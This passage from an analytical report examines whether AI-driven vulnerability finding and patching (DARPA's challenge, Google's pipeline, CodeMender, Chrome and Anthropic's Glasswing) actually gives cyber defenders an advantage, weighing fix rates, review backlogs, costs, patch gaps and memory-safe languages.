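Competition results don't show whether later systems fix a larger share of bugs either. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' automated systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities planted in open-source software. Carney reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* that together the systems found 54 of the 70 vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. These figures combine the results of all seven systems on bugs the organizers had chosen. When Shen and colleagues reran the top three systems separately with newer models, each solved between 30% and 48% of the PatchBench tasks.

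Google does not appear to have published a repeat of its 2024 measurement on an unfiltered queue of sanitizer bugs. Outsiders can't repeat it because the bugs are in what Meta calls a proprietary dataset. The Passerine result can't be converted into such a figure because several of its filters, such as the limit on patch length, depend on the developers' patch, which an open bug doesn't have yet. Rondon and colleagues point out that Google would first have to predict which open bugs would pass the filters.

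A proper repeat of the experiment would include every sanitizer bug that unit tests found over some period, even those nobody had fixed or reliably reproduced. It would give the old pipeline and a current agent the same budget for each bug, and count the fixes that code owners accepted and engineers did not later revert.

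## Does the result show that AI favours cyber defenders?

The result alone doesn't show that AI favours cyber defenders. Google's experiment showed that AI could reduce the effort needed for one defensive job at a company able to test and review the patches, and it didn't involve any attackers. But within weeks Google was using the 15% figure in a much broader argument.

Google's February 2024 policy paper, *Secure, Empower, Advance*, is about the "Defender's Dilemma", in which attackers need to succeed only once but defenders have to succeed every time. Google argued that AI could reverse this and give defenders "a decisive advantage over attackers", and cited the 15% as an early sign of AI's potential to fix vulnerabilities. It expected the rate to keep improving and repeated the argument that even a modest rate would save a lot of engineering effort.

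Google expected defenders to gain more from AI mainly because tens of thousands of small organizations know almost nothing about security, while every attacker already has some skill. Those organizations would therefore gain the most from an AI expert. This argument has little to do with patching. Google also expected AI to find vulnerabilities that only attackers and very rich security teams can find today. That argument does depend on patching, because a vulnerability that defenders know about is still dangerous until someone fixes it.

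Google cautioned that AI is "not a silver bullet", that attackers' use of it could lead to another arms race, and that defenders' advantage in training data is fragile. Google also used the paper to ask governments not to restrict training on public data or require opt-outs from AI security tools, so it had a reason to stress AI's benefits.

For the 15% to support Google's conclusion, several other things have to be true:

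- Fixing keeps pace with discovery.
- The fixes are correct.
- Reviewers can cope with the number of patches.
- Fixes reach users before attackers exploit the bugs.

Even then, attackers have AI too, so defenders would have to gain more from it than attackers do.

### When discovery speeds up

Suppose a company finds 10,000 bugs a year and its engineers have time to fix 8,500. An AI system that fixes 15% of the bugs would cover the other 1,500, provided the engineers work only on bugs the AI can't fix. If the company then finds twice as many bugs, the AI fixes 3,000, the engineers still fix 8,500, and 8,500 are left over. To clear them, the AI would have to fix 57.5% of all bugs, since (20,000 − 8,500) ÷ 20,000 = 0.575.

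| Bugs found per year | Left over if AI fixes 15% | AI fix rate needed to clear them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 15% |
| 20,000 | 8,500 | 57.5% |
| 40,000 | 25,500 | 78.8% |
| 100,000 | 76,500 | 91.5% |

Reviewing AI patches makes this harder because it takes time. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to fix a bug and 18 minutes to review enough AI patches to find a good one. If the same engineers do both jobs, the AI fix rate needed for 20,000 bugs rises from 57.5% to about 68%.

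On the other hand, the bugs were already in the software before they were found. In the year when discovery doubles, the company fixes 11,500 bugs instead of 10,000, so its software improves even as the backlog grows. The engineers can also start with the most dangerous bugs. The 8,500 unfixed bugs become a bigger problem if attackers are getting better at finding them, which is likely if they have similar tools.

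Some companies have reported increases as large as the one in the last row of the table. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a May update on a programme that gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Several of these organizations told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

### Google's fixes since 2024

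Google has also expanded its use of AI for patching. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent from Google DeepMind that had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. CodeMender has a debugger, fuzzing tools and a second LLM that compares the original and modified code. In one case, the crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, but the agent traced the cause to how the program tracked nested XML elements. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

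CodeMender's 72 fixes are fewer than the several hundred commits from the 2024 pipeline, but they went into other people's projects, including one with 4.5 million lines of code. Popa and Flynn don't say how many bugs CodeMender attempted, so its success rate can't be calculated from the 72 fixes.

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source software. According to Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), CodeMender can now attach a patch to a report of a memory-safety bug in a C or C++ project. It first checks that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. Google engineers then review the patch, but only temporarily, during the beta. If they stop, maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who run open-source projects) will have to catch bad patches themselves, as the first-round reviewers did in the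 2024 project.

The largest numbers come from Chrome. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), LLMs now draft candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities in the browser. One agent proposes several fixes, and a "critic" agent evaluates them and works with the first to improve the code. Other agents write tests before a developer reviews the result. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major releases combined.

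This is good evidence that a well-staffed company can fix bugs much faster than before, but the 1,072 is not a count of AI-written fixes. Developers may have rejected some of the drafts, rewritten others, or fixed bugs without using one. We also can't tell what share of bugs were fixed, because Google doesn't say how many were still open. Chrome had received more bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025, so its backlog could have grown even as it fixed a record number of bugs.

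### When other people have to fix the bugs

Open-source maintainers seem to be having a harder time. Anthropic wrote in its May update that progress on security now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch vulnerabilities, rather than find them. It had reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

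Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before disclosure, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and its reports were adding to an already overloaded system.

By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 6,009, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about one in eight. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many bugs that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

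The one-in-eight rate is provisional, because many of the reports were probably only weeks old. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic's public list of findings grew from 2,736 to 7,349 between early September and early November. The same post gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are the findings marked "fixed" on that list, while the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have released a patch. Neither number includes fixes that Glasswing partners made to their own software. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may be part of why it used the lower count.

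More than half of the findings that Anthropic reported (3,225) had not gone through an outside firm first, in some cases because maintainers had asked for every finding. Maintainers then have to check these findings themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity, Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The dashboard's 94.2% accuracy rate covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, so maintainers can't use it to judge how far to trust the rest.

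AI-written patches could help if they arrived with the bug reports, but a maintainer has to review the patches too. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many open-source communities have received AI patches with "net-negative value" once they count the time spent on triage and review. OSS-Fuzz therefore withholds its patches from projects that restrict AI code.

Companies fixing their own code have done better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

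Google's 2024 pipeline benefited from the company running the tests, paying the reviewers and employing the code owners. Its 95% acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the same patches arrived unannounced at a project with two volunteers.

Michael Duffy, the acting US federal chief information security officer, is also worried about the backlog. *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* (Miller, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we are piling up the vulnerabilities in need of remediation". But a large backlog doesn't mean that attackers are exploiting everything in it. VulnCheck had found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that it attributes to Anthropic. The others may be hard to exploit, or attackers may not have got to them yet.

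### Costs and mistakes

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI could come to help attackers more than defenders. Two of its reasons, running costs and unreliability, are relevant to patching.

The most capable AI systems cost a lot to run and often do better the longer they run. Defenders have to protect all their software, while attackers can focus on a small part of it. For example, if a thorough AI search cost $1,000 per program, a company with 5,000 programs would pay $5 million to search them all, while an attacker who picked ten would pay $10,000. Withers acknowledges that the price of any given level of ability has been falling at least tenfold a year, but the newest models remain expensive.

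This argument seems stronger for finding bugs than for fixing them. A repair system runs only on bugs that somebody has already found, and one fix to a shared library can protect everyone who installs it. But Kilian and Ingram say that continuously scanning large codebases for bugs with frontier models costs too much for most open-source projects, which is one reason Google still relies on fuzzing.

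Unreliability is a more serious problem for patching than for attacking. An attacker whose tool fails nine times out of ten can often try again, but a defender who installs a bad patch may break the system. Withers gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. He worries that faster attacks will push defenders towards automatic patching before it is reliable enough.

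Without human review, patches that pass the tests but are still wrong could reach users. Incomplete fixes also help attackers. In its policy paper, Google reported that over 40% of the zero-days it discovered in 2022 (vulnerabilities that attackers used before defenders knew about them) were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. Some of these variants may have come from similar mistakes elsewhere in the code rather than from bad patches, but in both cases fixing only the reported crash was not enough to prevent them.

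Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance. He says he spends more space on the opposite possibility because it would be so destabilizing, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

### Getting fixes to users

A correct, approved patch protects users only once it is running on their machines. For open-source software, publishing the fix can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can read it and work out what the bug was. The time between a fix appearing in public source code and reaching users' machines is called the patch gap. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that attackers now use AI to study published patches, so defenders have less time to distribute them.

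The 2024 project largely avoided this problem because it patched Google's internal codebase, where outsiders generally can't see fixes. Chrome's code is public, and a fix typically takes weeks to get from the main codebase to the version most people use. Google copies security fixes into the current version sooner, depending on their severity. It is also moving Chrome to a major release every two weeks, with security updates every week, and is testing two security updates a week.

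Users still have to restart Chrome to install a fix. Google says that triage, fixing, testing and release take one or two days in total, so much of the remaining risk can come from the wait for a restart. The company is developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it is running. On Macs, Chrome 150 already restarts itself to install an update if it has no windows open.

Google concludes that it is ensuring "the advantage remains firmly with defenders". The word "remains" is odd because Google's 2024 policy paper said that attackers outmatched defenders. The Chrome team supports the conclusion with counts of fixes and plans for faster updates. To show that the balance had changed, it would also need to measure attacks, for example by counting the users whom attackers compromised before an update reached them.

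Defenders can also keep up by having fewer bugs to fix. In the invented example, preventing half of the 20,000 bugs would bring the required AI fix rate back down from 57.5% to 15%. Google's checks on new Chrome code blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production in May 2026. CodeMender can also protect old code against buffer overflows by adding bounds checks. In 2023, attackers used a flaw in libwebp, an image library, against iPhones. Popa and Flynn say that such checks would have made the flaw unexploitable.

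For the longer term, Google is moving parts of Chrome to Rust, a memory-safe programming language. Ordinary Rust code prevents all four types of error that the 2024 pipeline fixed most often. The compiler rejects uninitialized values, data races and most temporal errors, and the program stops before an out-of-bounds access can do damage. Google is starting with components that have had many bugs, such as image decoders and font software. But the vast majority of Chrome's code is still in C++, so Chrome will need patches for many years.
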